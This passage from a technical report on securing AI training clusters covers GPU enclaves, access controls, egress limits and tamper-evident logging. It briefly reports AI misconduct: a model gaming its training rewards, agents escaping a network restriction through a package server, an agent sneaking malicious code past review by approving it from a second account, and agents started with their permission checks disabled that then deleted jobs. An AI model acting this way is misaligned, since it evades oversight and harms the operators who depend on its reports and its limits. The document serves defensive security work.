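Data going back to the CPU follows the same route in reverse. An H100, a GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, has eight such engines. Each engine has four keys, because ordinary programs and the operating system each use a separate key for each direction. Each channel also has a counter that advances with every message. If the GPU has received messages 1 to 3 and an attacker resubmits message 2, the GPU tries to decrypt it as message 4. The check fails, and the GPU rejects the message.

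Commands sent to the GPU also need protection. An attacker who could not read the weights but could control the GPU might make it copy them elsewhere. In confidential mode, the driver signs or encrypts its commands, and the GPU verifies them before running them. The copy engines also encrypt anything that leaves the protected region. Once a computing unit has accessed that region, the hardware prevents it from accessing unprotected memory.

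A training machine has eight GPUs, and most of their traffic goes over NVLink. On Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA supports several GPUs in one enclave through a "Protected PCIe" mode, which encrypts PCIe but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. The provider has to assign the whole group of GPUs to one tenant, and the tenant has to trust that nobody is intercepting the NVLink traffic.

The newer Blackwell generation can encrypt NVLink too. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this on a server with eight B300 GPUs. They ran two confidential virtual machines with two GPUs each, and measured 510 GB per second between the two GPUs in one of them. With four GPUs, they confirmed the connections but did not run a GPU program. A software bug on the host blocked their tests of the eight-GPU configuration that the example job needs, although NVIDIA lists it as supported.

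Attestation also has a gap. A host program called Fabric Manager sets up the switches that carry NVLink traffic. The tenant can verify the GPUs and see whether the connections are healthy, but cannot verify Fabric Manager or the routes it has programmed.

The protection differs at each point along the data's route:

| Where the data is | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encryption and control of access | Flaws in the processor or its firmware |
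| PCIe | Encryption through bounce buffers | Timing and some control information |
| GPU memory | Firewall | Probing inside the chip package |
| NVLink, Hopper | Exclusive use by one tenant | Interception of unencrypted traffic |
| NVLink, Blackwell | Encryption | Switch software that the tenant cannot verify |
| Network between machines | None from the enclave | Interception, unless the tenant adds encryption |
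| Storage | None from the enclave | Theft or alteration, unless the tenant adds encryption |

The network is the most serious gap for training. NVIDIA states that applications must create their own secure channels, but PyTorch sends its training traffic unencrypted. During a forward pass in the example job, each machine sends its own 25 GB of weights and receives the other 175 GB from its group. Anyone who recorded all of one machine's network traffic could reconstruct the entire model after a single pass, even if every enclave worked perfectly.

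The tenant can encrypt this traffic, but this slows training, partly because enclaves can block the direct transfers between GPUs and network cards that make clusters fast. A later section covers the slowdowns and TDISP, a standard that could give trusted devices direct access to an enclave's memory.

### How machines admit one another to a job

Before a machine sends weights or gradients to another, it should verify that the other is also running approved software in an enclave. The machines could check one another's evidence directly, which for 64 machines would mean checking 2,016 pairs in both directions.

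It is simpler for all the machines to attest to one service that the tenant controls. The service gives each approved machine a credential, and the machines use these credentials to recognize one another and set up encrypted connections. A machine that fails attestation gets no credential, so it cannot join.

*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works this way, although it attests each server's programmable network card, or DPU, instead of an enclave. The tenant checks the software on every card before giving each one a unique secret key. The cards use these keys to authenticate one another, and they block all traffic except encrypted connections to machines the tenant has named in advance.

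Throughout the run, each machine that replaces a failed one has to attest before it can take over, so a broken attestation service could hold up the whole job. The service is also an attractive target because it can admit an attacker's machine or release keys that protect the whole model.

A credential does not show that a machine is still safe. If an attacker breaks in after launch, the machine keeps its credential, and attesting again might not reveal the break-in because the launch measurements would be the same.

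### What an independent study of NVIDIA's design found

Much of what outsiders know about GPU confidential mode comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. NVIDIA has published only general descriptions and parts of the software, so the researchers pieced together the design from patents, talks, open-source drivers and experiments. They modified the drivers to record communication with the GPU, then examined the shared memory that a malicious host could see.

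Researchers tested the firewall around the GPU's control registers with a program that read the entire 16 MB register area in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned nonzero values. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, and 99.78% returned zero. This is good evidence that the firewall hides most registers, but 1,042 fields remained readable, and the researchers could not determine what most of them did.

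They also examined six routes by which data or commands travel between the virtual machine and the GPU. Among the weaknesses they reported were:

- **Management commands.** The commands themselves were encrypted, but information about their order and status was readable. An attacker might be able to make the system skip, repeat or reorder commands.
- **Memory transfers.** Large transfers took longer than small ones, so an attacker could estimate their size from the timing.
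- **Erasing memory.** The instructions to erase GPU memory were signed but readable, and the signal that the GPU had finished was unprotected, so an attacker could tamper with it.

The researchers reported these problems to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed information. They did not steal a model or demonstrate a complete attack. For a training job, the leaks would probably reveal more about when and how the GPU was working than about the values of the weights.

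But the researchers could not inspect the most important route, which runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. CUDA transfers the training data, weights and program code, and its main components are closed-source. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* marks the route's confidentiality and integrity as unknown and offers "reasoned speculation" about how the protection works. The study also tested only one H100 at a time, so its experiments did not cover NVLink or the eight-GPU machines used for large training jobs.

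Access to all the source code would answer many of these questions, but it would not show whether the factory built the chip as specified or whether the provider configured a particular server as intended. Attestation can detect many wrong settings, but it relies on the same hardware to report them correctly. Researchers can find some of the flaws that a design analysis cannot reveal only by attacking real hardware, and several such attacks have broken the guarantees of commercial enclaves, as a later section describes.

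### What an enclave stops

**A neighboring tenant** who breaches shared storage gains much less if the tenant with 64 machines encrypts its checkpoints and releases the key only to approved enclaves. The neighbor might still delete the files or overload the network. If the neighbor rented the server earlier and left malicious firmware on it, attestation may expose the firmware, but only if the measurements cover that component. GPU confidential mode also erases protected memory before the GPU becomes available to another customer.

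**Malicious code inside the job** remains about as dangerous as it would be without an enclave, because it runs inside the enclave and can probably obtain whatever keys the job uses. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists malicious system images and vulnerable programs among the dangers that confidential virtual machines do not address. If a developer unknowingly includes a malicious package in the image the tenant approves, the measurements will match and the key broker will release the key. Attestation does help if someone changes the image after approval.

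Enclaves also do nothing to correct false gradients, which encryption between machines will deliver intact.

**An attacker who controls the host** is the main threat that secure enclaves are designed to counter. If they work as designed, the attacker cannot use the hypervisor to read the weights, extract keys from memory or attach a debugging tool. The attacker can still switch the machine off, block its network or refuse to start it. Enclaves cannot prevent this, and NVIDIA leaves availability to the provider.

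An attacker who controls the job scheduler can be more dangerous than one who controls the host. If a machine runs any program the scheduler sends, the attacker can send one that copies the weights from inside the enclave. To prevent this, the tenant can either run the scheduler in an attested enclave and restrict who may submit jobs, or configure the machines to reject unapproved programs. Confidential AI's version of Kubernetes treats the control plane as an adversary because the control plane could give a malicious container a false identity.

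**An attacker with physical access** can no longer learn much from a stolen drive or memory chip, or from a simple probe on the PCIe connection. Sources differ on which other physical attacks an enclave should withstand. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* assumes that attackers may have physical access to the server and excludes only sophisticated attacks, such as opening the GPU package. NVIDIA's more cautious deployment guidance lists physical attacks in general among the remaining risks. A tenant with powerful enemies should plan around NVIDIA's guidance.

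Side channels remain a risk in all four positions, and NVIDIA excludes them from its promises.

### Containing code that the tenant does not trust

Ordinary enclaves don't protect the tenant from the training software, which typically includes an operating system, GPU drivers, PyTorch and many smaller packages. Few tenants can check all of this code. A tenant can use the software without fully trusting it by running it in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do.

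Lee and colleagues discuss two systems, Erebor and Hecate, that put sandboxes inside confidential virtual machines. This approach has a weakness because the untrusted code and the sandbox share a processor. Even if the code cannot send a file, it can use a covert channel, such as slowing the processor in a pattern that reveals a secret to an observer.

IOValve treats a whole bare-metal server as the sandbox, with no enclave on the main server. The barrier is outside the processor, at the DPU, which is the server's only connection to the outside world. The tenant checks the DPU's software through attestation, and the DPU then resets the server and installs the tenant's system image. The untrusted software can then run freely on the server but can communicate only through the DPU.

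Even in encrypted traffic, malicious code could send signals by varying the size or timing of its messages. The DPU therefore sends packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals. It fills gaps with meaningless data and holds back any excess, so an observer on the network sees the same pattern however much the server sends. This method suits training better than running a chatbot because training machines exchange data in large, regular batches.

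The server could also try to send a signal by overloading its own memory to delay the network card. Lee and colleagues found that heavy memory use on an ordinary server raised the average network delay from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds, a 44% increase that an observer could easily detect. With IOValve, which keeps outgoing messages in the DPU's separate memory, the delay rose only from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds.

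Fine-tuning two Llama 3 models took 2.1% to 4.1% longer with IOValve. But the test cluster had only two servers, each with one older GPU. Faster GPUs would spend less time on calculation, which could make network delays more noticeable. IOValve slowed large collective operations by 18.7% to 39.1% when Lee and colleagues tested them alone. A larger cluster could add further delays because each DPU serves its partners in turn, whether or not they need data at that moment.

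IOValve probably protects better than an enclave against a malicious software package that tries to steal training data. It does not replace an enclave in other respects, because it relies on the provider's hardware and physical security and is not designed to protect the integrity of the calculation. A compromised server can still send false gradients to its approved partners.

### Removing the CPU from the trusted computing base

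NVIDIA's design requires the tenant to trust the CPU, the GPU and everything inside the confidential virtual machine. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) proposes trusting only the AI chip. Its system uses Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit (NPU) that does much the same work as a GPU. The host still runs PyTorch and issues instructions, but it handles the model and data only in encrypted form.

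The host first copies the encrypted model and data into the NPU's memory. When the host gives the command to run the model, the NPU cuts off the host's access to that memory and only then decrypts the contents. If it can't cut off access, it stops without decrypting anything. The NPU encrypts the result before it lets the host read any of the memory again.

A malicious host could still try to misuse the instructions, for example by inserting a task that copies the weights into the output. To prevent this, the model's owner supplies a cryptographic code for the approved programs and their order. Before it starts, the NPU checks the tasks in its queue against this code and runs them only if they match.

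This design could reduce the danger from flawed code inside a job, because a malicious PyTorch package on the host could read only encrypted weights. The tenant would still have to trust the programs that run on the NPU, and Huawei's chip and firmware. Dhar and colleagues also exclude side channels and denial-of-service attacks from their threat model.

A working version required changes to the NPU's firmware and other software, but no new hardware. It generally added less than 0.1% to inference time for the Llama models tested. For a much smaller model, it added from 0.91% with long inputs to about 16% with very short ones.

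Dhar and colleagues say the same approach works for training, but they did not measure it. Training would be more demanding than their tests because the example job would need secure connections among 512 chips and would have to send gradients and checkpoints out of each machine repeatedly. *Ascend-CC* shows that a chip can protect a model without a trusted CPU, but its tests ran models on a single NPU and did not include this traffic.

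## How access controls limit what a compromised instance can reach

An attacker inside the tenant's job is already past the enclave's protections. What else the attacker can reach depends on which other systems accept requests from the compromised machine, and on a cluster built for convenience, most of them do.

Suppose the attacker has administrator rights on one of the 64 machines. The table shows what that machine can typically reach if neither the tenant nor the provider has restricted it.

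| What the machine can reach | What an attacker could do there | Control that narrows the path |
|---|---|---|
| The other 63 machines, by passwordless login | Run programs on them | A separate identity for each job and machine |
| All the training data | Copy or alter it | Permission to read only the assigned files |
| All the checkpoints | Steal, alter or delete them | Write-only access |
| Other internal systems and the internet | Look for weak services and send data out | Default-deny network rules and an egress limit |
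| The Kubernetes control plane | Start a container that takes over its host | Admission rules |
| The InfiniBand network | Find or reconfigure other tenants' machines | Partition and management keys |
| The server's management controller and network card | Install lasting firmware or remove firewall rules | Closed management networks and a card that does not trust the host |

The training job needs very little access beyond the exchange of weights and gradients between each machine and the 63 others. Access controls can't block that exchange, so an attacker on a compromised machine can still copy the layers that pass through its GPUs and send false gradients.

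### Job identities and storage permissions

Many clusters run a job under the account of the researcher who started it. The job can then do anything that researcher can, including reading other projects' checkpoints. Under the principle of least privilege, the job instead has its own account with only the permissions it needs.

The job also has to prove its identity without keeping a permanent password on disk. When the scheduler starts the job, it can issue a signed token that names the job and the machine it runs on. The training program presents the token to a credential service, which checks the signature and returns a storage credential that expires after a set time, such as an hour. The program renews the credential for as long as the job runs.

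An attacker who copies a one-hour credential ten minutes after it is issued can use it elsewhere for another 50 minutes, whereas a permanent key works until someone notices the theft and revokes the key. But an attacker who stays on the machine can keep renewing the credential. To prevent this, the tenant has to revoke the machine's right to renew, which is practical only if each machine has its own identity. If all 64 machines share an identity, revoking that identity's right to renew stops the whole job.

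Storage permissions can be just as narrow. If the model sees each training example only once, each machine needs one sixty-fourth of the data over the entire run, and a service can grant access to a few files, or "shards," at a time. Narrow permissions protect less if training repeats the data. If the service gives each machine a new random sixty-fourth every day, an attacker who stays on one machine will have seen about 38% of the data after 30 days and half after 44.

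The job writes checkpoints regularly but reads one only when it starts or recovers from a failure. Its everyday account can therefore have permission to create checkpoint files but not to read, overwrite or delete them. For a restart, the scheduler can issue a separate, temporary identity that can read only one checkpoint. An attacker might crash the job to trigger a restart, so it helps to let each machine read only its own share of the checkpoint.

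An attacker with write-only access can still save a corrupted checkpoint, but the tenant can return to an earlier one that the attacker could not change. Developers sometimes need to do this even without an attack. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on its Claude Mythos Preview model in February 2026 because the model was learning to game its training rewards.

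### Network rules and admission rules

Kubernetes normally lets every container on a cluster connect to every other, and many clusters also allow connections to any address on the internet. A default-deny rule blocks every connection the tenant has not allowed. A training machine needs to connect only to its 63 partners, the storage servers, the scheduler, the credential service, a log collector and perhaps a server that supplies approved software packages.

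Each service on the list is still a possible way out. Nanos and colleagues describe how AI agents at OpenAI exploited a package server in 2026 to reach the internet from an environment that did not allow it. Exceptions also accumulate as engineers fix urgent problems, so the tenant should test the rules regularly. Anthropic runs such tests automatically, checking that two machines can't exchange traffic if they aren't supposed to.

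Software on each machine often enforces network access rules, but an attacker with administrator rights may be able to switch it off. RDMA traffic bypasses most of that software. Switches, or a network card that the attacker cannot control, therefore also need to enforce the important rules.

An attacker who cannot connect to another machine may still be able to use Kubernetes to start a container there. A "privileged" container has almost the same powers as the host's administrator, and one with access to the host's files may be able to read other jobs' credentials. Admission rules check each request before the container starts and reject those with dangerous settings. Hugging Face had no such rule on a cluster that intruders took over in July 2026.

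Admission rules are hard to apply strictly on GPU clusters because drivers, network software and monitoring tools often need privileged containers. The operator has to exempt them, and an attacker who can create containers in the exempt group avoids the rule. Some attacks need no suspicious settings. Nanos and colleagues demonstrated one that uses a flaw in older versions of NVIDIA's container software, where a specially prepared image could run code as the host's administrator before the container started. A rule that checks only for privileged settings would miss this, but one that accepts only images signed by the tenant would stop an attacker from introducing a new image.

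On clusters that use Slurm, jobs often run directly under ordinary user accounts, without containers. The closest equivalent to container-level controls is to deny those accounts administrator rights and restrict who can submit jobs.

### Separation below the operating system

On InfiniBand, a program called the subnet manager configures the switches and network cards and gives each machine a list of partition keys, or P_Keys. Every ordinary packet carries one of these keys, and the receiving card drops the packet if the key matches none on its list.

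Besides giving the tenant's 64 machines a private partition, the provider has to restrict the default partition, which normally includes every machine on the network. On two clusters that Nanos and colleagues tested, the provider had created a private partition but left the default one open, so the researchers could still see machines outside their own group.

P_Keys work only if tenants cannot change the lists. Network devices ignore configuration commands that lack the right management key, or M_Key, so an unauthorized machine cannot reconfigure them. Another key, the SA_Key, protects the network's central directory from unauthorized changes. When the switches add up gradients themselves, a feature called SHARP, a further key ensures that only approved switches take part.

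These keys mainly protect other tenants. The compromised machine must share a partition with the 63 machines it works with, so the keys do not stop it from attacking them.

Tenants should also have no access to the network that connects the servers' baseboard management controllers, to the management ports on network cards, or to logins on shared switches. On a bare-metal server, blocking access to the management network may not be enough, because anyone with administrator access to the server can often send commands to the controller through a connection inside the machine. The provider has to restrict that connection too.

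Programmable network cards also need access controls. By default, NVIDIA's BlueField cards leave open a private link called RShim that an attacker with administrator rights on the server could use to remove the card's firewall rules. NVIDIA's stricter "zero-trust" mode disables the link and restricts the server's ability to install firmware on the card.

When a tenant leaves, the provider should reinstall the operating system and firmware on both the card and the server, including the firmware for the management controller and the firmware that starts the server. If malicious firmware controls the update process, it could report success without replacing itself. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, a fixed component that verifies software before it runs.

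### Two-person approval and the provider's staff

A training job uses the weights continuously, so nobody can approve each access. Two-person approval applies to people who want to log in to a training machine, download a checkpoint or change the training code. One employee submits a request, and if another approves it, the system grants temporary permission for that action.

Requiring approval does little against an instance that is already compromised, because the job running on it has been approved. It helps more against an attacker who has stolen one employee's account and wants to download the weights or start a new job that copies them.

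The approvals have to come from two different people who understand the request. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent hid the code in a legitimate bug fix and approved the change from a second account it controlled, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's report of the same name.

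The provider's staff may be able to access the machines without the tenant's approval. On one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, a single provider key gave administrator access to every machine without a password. Anyone who stole a key like that could take over all 64 machines in the example.

This is one reason large developers often rent bare-metal servers and give the provider only read access. They install their own operating system, decide who has an account and avoid the provider's hypervisor. The provider's technicians can still see the temperatures and error reports they need to replace failing hardware.

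The cloud provider still controls the building, the power and usually the management controllers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, points out that Anthropic's commitment to resist corporate espionage covers espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic also rents computing power from these companies, so the security of its weights depends partly on their security.

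### How long an egress limit delays a theft

An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the cluster, is especially useful for protecting weights because they are so large. Stealing them takes at least their size in bits divided by the limit in bits per second. At a limit of 10 gigabits per second, copying out one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes at least 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

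| Egress limit | Full checkpoint (1 TB) | Weights only (200 GB) | Compressed weights (50 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

An attacker can shorten the theft by shrinking the data first. Most of the example model's one-terabyte checkpoint would be information needed only to continue training, so an attacker who just wants to use the model can take the 200 GB of weights. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to four reduces this to 50 GB, usually with some loss of quality. At 1 megabit per second, copying 50 GB takes less than five days, compared with 93 days for the full checkpoint.

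If the limit on outbound data applies to each machine separately, an attacker can steal data faster by splitting it across machines. An attacker who controls all 64 machines could send out the full checkpoint in 35 hours at 1 megabit per second each, or the compressed weights in 1.7 hours. The limit therefore has to cover the total data leaving the cluster, including backups and management traffic. Even then, it may not slow copying within the provider's network, where an attacker with sufficient permissions might copy a checkpoint to another customer's storage account. Anthropic blocks this route by preventing anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

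**Legitimate traffic** leaves less capacity for the attacker. If it uses 60 of the 100 megabits per second, stealing a terabyte takes 56 hours instead of 22. But it makes a theft harder to notice, and large transfers may force the tenant to raise the limit. Lablup's cluster saved a 1.3 TB checkpoint about every two and a quarter hours. Sending each one to another site before the next was ready would require about 1.3 gigabits per second, enough to steal a terabyte in 1.7 hours. A tenant that needs to send such large backups could use a separate connection that leads only to the backup site and keep a low limit on everything else.

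The delay helps only if someone notices the theft in time. When Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress limits in May 2025, it said its systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make an undetected theft very difficult. No practical limit protects small secrets, because a 10-kilobyte file of passwords takes less than a tenth of a second to send even at 1 megabit per second.

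### What Anthropic has published about its controls

In an April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed its ten most notable controls for protecting weights. They include egress limits, approval by a second employee, separation between networks of different sensitivity, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Three of the ten mainly concern employees and their computers: a ban on unapproved software, physical security keys for logging in, and a rule that only approved devices can reach systems containing weights. These three make it harder for an attacker to reach the cluster.

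*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the same ten controls, but notes that the published version redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which, so outsiders cannot tell which controls have gaps.

Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods. Its definition of a sophisticated insider includes anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The protections are therefore not designed to stop the employees who would normally use the two-person approval process.

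Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026 and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic said that by the end of August it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also said that its computing clusters blocked all outbound traffic by default and that its internal services had to verify each other's identity before communicating.

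Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that the company had also built prototypes of "air-gapped" working environments, which have no connection to outside networks. Anthropic built them mainly to measure how much isolation reduced productivity, and did not develop matching physical security. In May it had been skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. It also added goals for physical and platform security because it was building more data centers and using more bare-metal servers.

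### How access controls fail

Access controls cannot easily distinguish a legitimate user from an attacker with stolen credentials. One partial remedy is to reject sensitive requests from outside approved networks, as Anthropic does. This stops an attacker from using stolen credentials on a home computer, but not from sending requests through a compromised training machine, which is already on an approved network.

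In 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a software flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider alerted Anthropic in April. The company then contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not obtain any weights, but the case shows that a key can keep working for a long time if its misuse looks like normal activity.

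**Over-broad roles** cause damage even without an attacker. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs. Limiting its account to deleting jobs the account had created would have prevented the mistake.

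Roles tend to accumulate permissions because a missing one stops work immediately, while an unnecessary one has no visible effect. Tenants can counter this by regularly comparing the permissions each account has with those it has used, and removing the unused ones.

Many organizations keep a powerful emergency account that bypasses the normal checks, because engineers need another way in if the approval system fails while a training run is down. An attacker who finds the account's password can bypass the checks too. An attacker might also cause an outage so that someone uses the account on a compromised machine. The tenant can store the password offline in two parts, send an alert whenever anyone uses the account, and change the password after each use.

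**A compromised control plane** can defeat several of these defenses at once, because it may issue the identities and set the network and admission rules. An attacker could create a job with a legitimate identity, give it access to the checkpoints and exempt it from every restriction. The danger is greater when several tenants share a control plane, which Nanos and colleagues consider bad design.

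A private control plane removes the risk from other tenants, but an attacker could still break into it through the tenant's own job. The tenant can reduce the damage by managing some permissions outside the control plane. For example, storage permissions can belong to a separate account that the scheduler cannot change, and a key broker outside the cluster can release decryption keys only to approved software. The attacker could still halt the run, but would need to break into another system to read the stored checkpoints.

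## How audit logs survive a compromise and what they can prove

Attackers often try to remove the evidence of a break-in. *VCAUSE* (Song, Zhou et al., 2026) cites reports that 72% of security analysts have encountered log tampering. An attacker with administrator rights on one of the 64 machines can edit or delete the log files stored there. The tenant therefore needs records that this attacker cannot reach, or at least cannot change without leaving a trace.

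### What to record, and where

A training cluster should record at least the seven kinds of events in the table. A component outside the compromised machine also handles each event and can make its own entry.

| Event | What the entry should contain | Witness outside the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Credential use | The identity, the request and the machine it came from | Credential service, and the system that accepted the credential |
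| Key release | The attestation evidence and the name of the key | Key broker |
| Job submission | The person or program responsible, the system image and the settings | Scheduler or Kubernetes control plane |
| Code and data versions | Hashes of the training code, packages and data files | Code repository, image registry and storage servers |
| Checkpoint read | The account, the file and the amount of data | Storage servers |
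| Administrator action | The person, the approver and the command | Login gateway and approval system |
| Outgoing traffic | The destination, time and volume | Switches, or a network card that the machine cannot control |

Guo and Tomlinson consider logging essential at data transfer nodes, the gateways that move datasets between a cluster and outside storage.

Logs from separate components help only if one intruder cannot control them all. An attacker who takes over the control plane can also falsify the scheduler's log. If every component sends its entries to the same server, anyone with that server's administrator password may be able to change them all.

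Some events are visible only on the machine itself, such as how an ordinary user gained administrator rights. Security teams usually reconstruct these from system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system's kernel, but common logging rules miss most of the important ones. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) compared seven sets of rules with 164 published attacks on the Linux kernel. The best set would have recorded an average of 15.4% of the system calls in an attack, and five of the seven would each have recorded nothing for more than 40% of the attacks. Recording every call with Linux's standard tool, auditd, added as much as 261% overhead in the paper's tests.

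In training clusters, system call logs also miss RDMA transfers, because these bypass the kernel. The logs can record that a program set up an RDMA connection, but not what it then read from another machine's memory. For that, the tenant would need records from the network hardware.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 500 records that an account read a checkpoint. If an attacker changes the account name, the entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. The attacker can update entry 501, but then its hash no longer matches the one in entry 502, and so on to the end of the log.

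An attacker can quickly recalculate the whole chain, so a chain stored only on the compromised machine gives no protection. The tenant also has to publish the latest hash, typically only 32 bytes long, or store it where the attacker cannot change it. That hash depends on every earlier entry, so a rewritten chain will end in a different value.

Checking one old entry in a chain means recalculating every hash after it. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, remains. In a tree of eight entries, someone checking entry 3 needs only three other hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. They combine these with the hash of entry 3 and compare the result with the published root.

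These extra hashes are called an inclusion proof. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with about a million (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but it cannot show that a search returned every relevant entry. If an account read ten checkpoints, a dishonest log server could return nine of the entries, each with a valid proof. Song and colleagues' system, VCause, sorts records by time and by the program or file involved, so it can also prove that no matching record exists. It adds a digest of the events connected to each record, which lets an investigator check that the results don't omit part of an attack. VCause took 49 milliseconds to produce a proof for an analysis of 100,000 connected records. It added less than 1% overhead on the monitored machines and 3.36% in the cloud.

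A log's value as evidence also depends on who holds the latest hash. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), Amazon's CloudTrail service protects its logs of cloud activity with digests, but customers have to trust Amazon as the operator. That trust is reasonable for a tenant worried about outside hackers, but the digests are weak evidence in a dispute with Amazon. The tenant can reduce the problem by regularly copying the digests to a system that Amazon does not run.

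### A break-in between two published hashes

Suppose a machine writes 1,000 log entries a second and publishes the latest hash every minute. It publishes one at 12:00:00, and an intruder gains control of the logger at 12:00:30.

| When the machine wrote the entries | What the intruder can do |
|---|---|
| Before 12:00:00 | Delete or change the local copies, but the result will not match the published hash |
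| 12:00:00 to 12:00:30 | Rewrite or delete all 30,000 entries undetected, then publish a matching hash at 12:01:00 |
| After 12:00:30 | Write false entries, or none |

The 30,000 vulnerable entries are probably the most valuable because they may show how the intruder got in. Publishing a hash every second would leave at most 1,000 entries vulnerable, but even this is too slow for some attacks. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, studied published exploits for three recent Linux flaws and found that every exploit finished within 15 milliseconds.

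**Immediate forwarding** sends each entry to a separate server, which accepts new entries but does not let the machine change old ones. Mishra and Sekar's system, WinSeal, typically leaves entries vulnerable for 0.7 to 5 milliseconds. In the example, the intruder could alter about five entries instead of 30,000. But if the network fails, even for less than a second, entries accumulate on the machine and the intruder can alter more of them.

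**Evolving keys** work without a network connection. The logger and an auditor start with the same secret key. The logger uses it to calculate a short tag for the first entry, then derives a new key from it and erases the old one. It repeats this for every entry. The derivation cannot be reversed, so an intruder who finds the current key at 12:00:30 cannot recover the earlier ones. The auditor still has the first key and can recalculate every tag. The intruder can delete the 30,000 entries but cannot forge replacements, so the auditor will notice that entries are missing.

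The key has to change quickly. *Forward Secure Sealing*, from the documentation for Ghaf, a security-focused Linux platform, describes a system that seals groups of entries at set intervals. An intruder could still alter entries written since the last seal, as in the example with hashes.

Storing the tags safely is also difficult. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a "truncation attack" on KennyLoggings, an earlier system that stored its tags unencrypted. An intruder could delete the most recent entries and restore an older tag, so the shortened log would appear complete. Zhao and colleagues' system, Nitro, encrypts the tags it stores.

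Evolving keys reveal that an intruder has deleted log entries but cannot restore them. Mishra and Sekar note that without those entries, investigators may have to assume that everything on the machine is compromised. They see deterrence as the main benefit of detection, because an attacker may prefer leaving traces that nobody might notice to deleting them and certainly revealing the break-in. WinSeal can combine both methods, so that the server preserves nearly all the evidence and the keys reveal any tampering with the rest.

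### False new entries

None of these methods ensures that new entries are true. A hash chain preserves a false entry as reliably as a true one. Once an intruder controls a machine's operating system, they also control what the machine reports, so Gandhi and colleagues treat every entry the machine makes after that point as worthless.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares such a log to a flight log written by the aircraft's own crew. Even an honest, tamper-evident log is only as trustworthy as the system that produced it. The paper recommends adding hardware attestation, which it compares to a flight recorder sealed by its manufacturer. For a training job, attestation can verify the logging software at startup, but not the data an intruder feeds it later.

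The best way to catch false entries is to compare a machine's log with records kept outside that machine. If the log shows no unusual activity but the storage servers recorded the machine reading 200 GB of old checkpoints, the log is probably false or incomplete. The tenant can also require every machine to send a numbered entry every few seconds, so that an intruder cannot turn logging off unnoticed.

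False gradients are harder to catch because the outside systems in the table do not record them. The other machines would have to log at least the size of each contribution before adding it to the total, and this would still miss small changes made over many steps.

### How well hardware protects logs

Some research systems move new log entries to a place that even the machine's administrator cannot reach. *HardLog* describes a separate audit device that immediately stores the most critical events. Gandhi and colleagues report that it immediately protects only 11 types of system calls and can take up to 15 milliseconds to protect the rest. That is longer than the roughly 5 milliseconds they needed to load and run malicious code that overwrote data in a computer's memory.

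OmniLog copies each log entry into protected memory before the system call can proceed. The protected memory belongs to a small program with more privileges than the operating system, which later writes the entries to permanent storage.

*The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024) argues that many log-protection systems rely on too much trusted software. HitchHiker, the system it presents, reduces the trusted computing base and protects log entries in small batches. It cut the delay before entries are protected by 93.3% to 99.3% compared with the previous best system.

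The table compares these systems with three that use only software: WinSeal, Nitro and QuickLog2, an older system based on evolving keys.

| System | Measured overhead | Entries exposed or lost |
|---|---|---|
| OmniLog | 3.2% on Arm processors, 3.6% on x86 | Designed to expose none written before the break-in |
| HitchHiker | Under 6% | Exposed for a short, adjustable time |
| WinSeal with forwarding | 9.5% | Exposed for 0.7 to 5 milliseconds |
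| WinSeal with forwarding and evolving keys | 15% | Same exposure, but tampering is detectable |
| Nitro | Less than a quarter of QuickLog2's, on average, in ordinary programs | 0% to 2.2% lost under heavy load |
| QuickLog2 | 15.9% to 895.1% | 31% to 98% lost under heavy load |

The overhead figures come from different programs and computers, so they do not give a reliable ranking. WinSeal, for example, was tested on programs chosen because they make many system calls.

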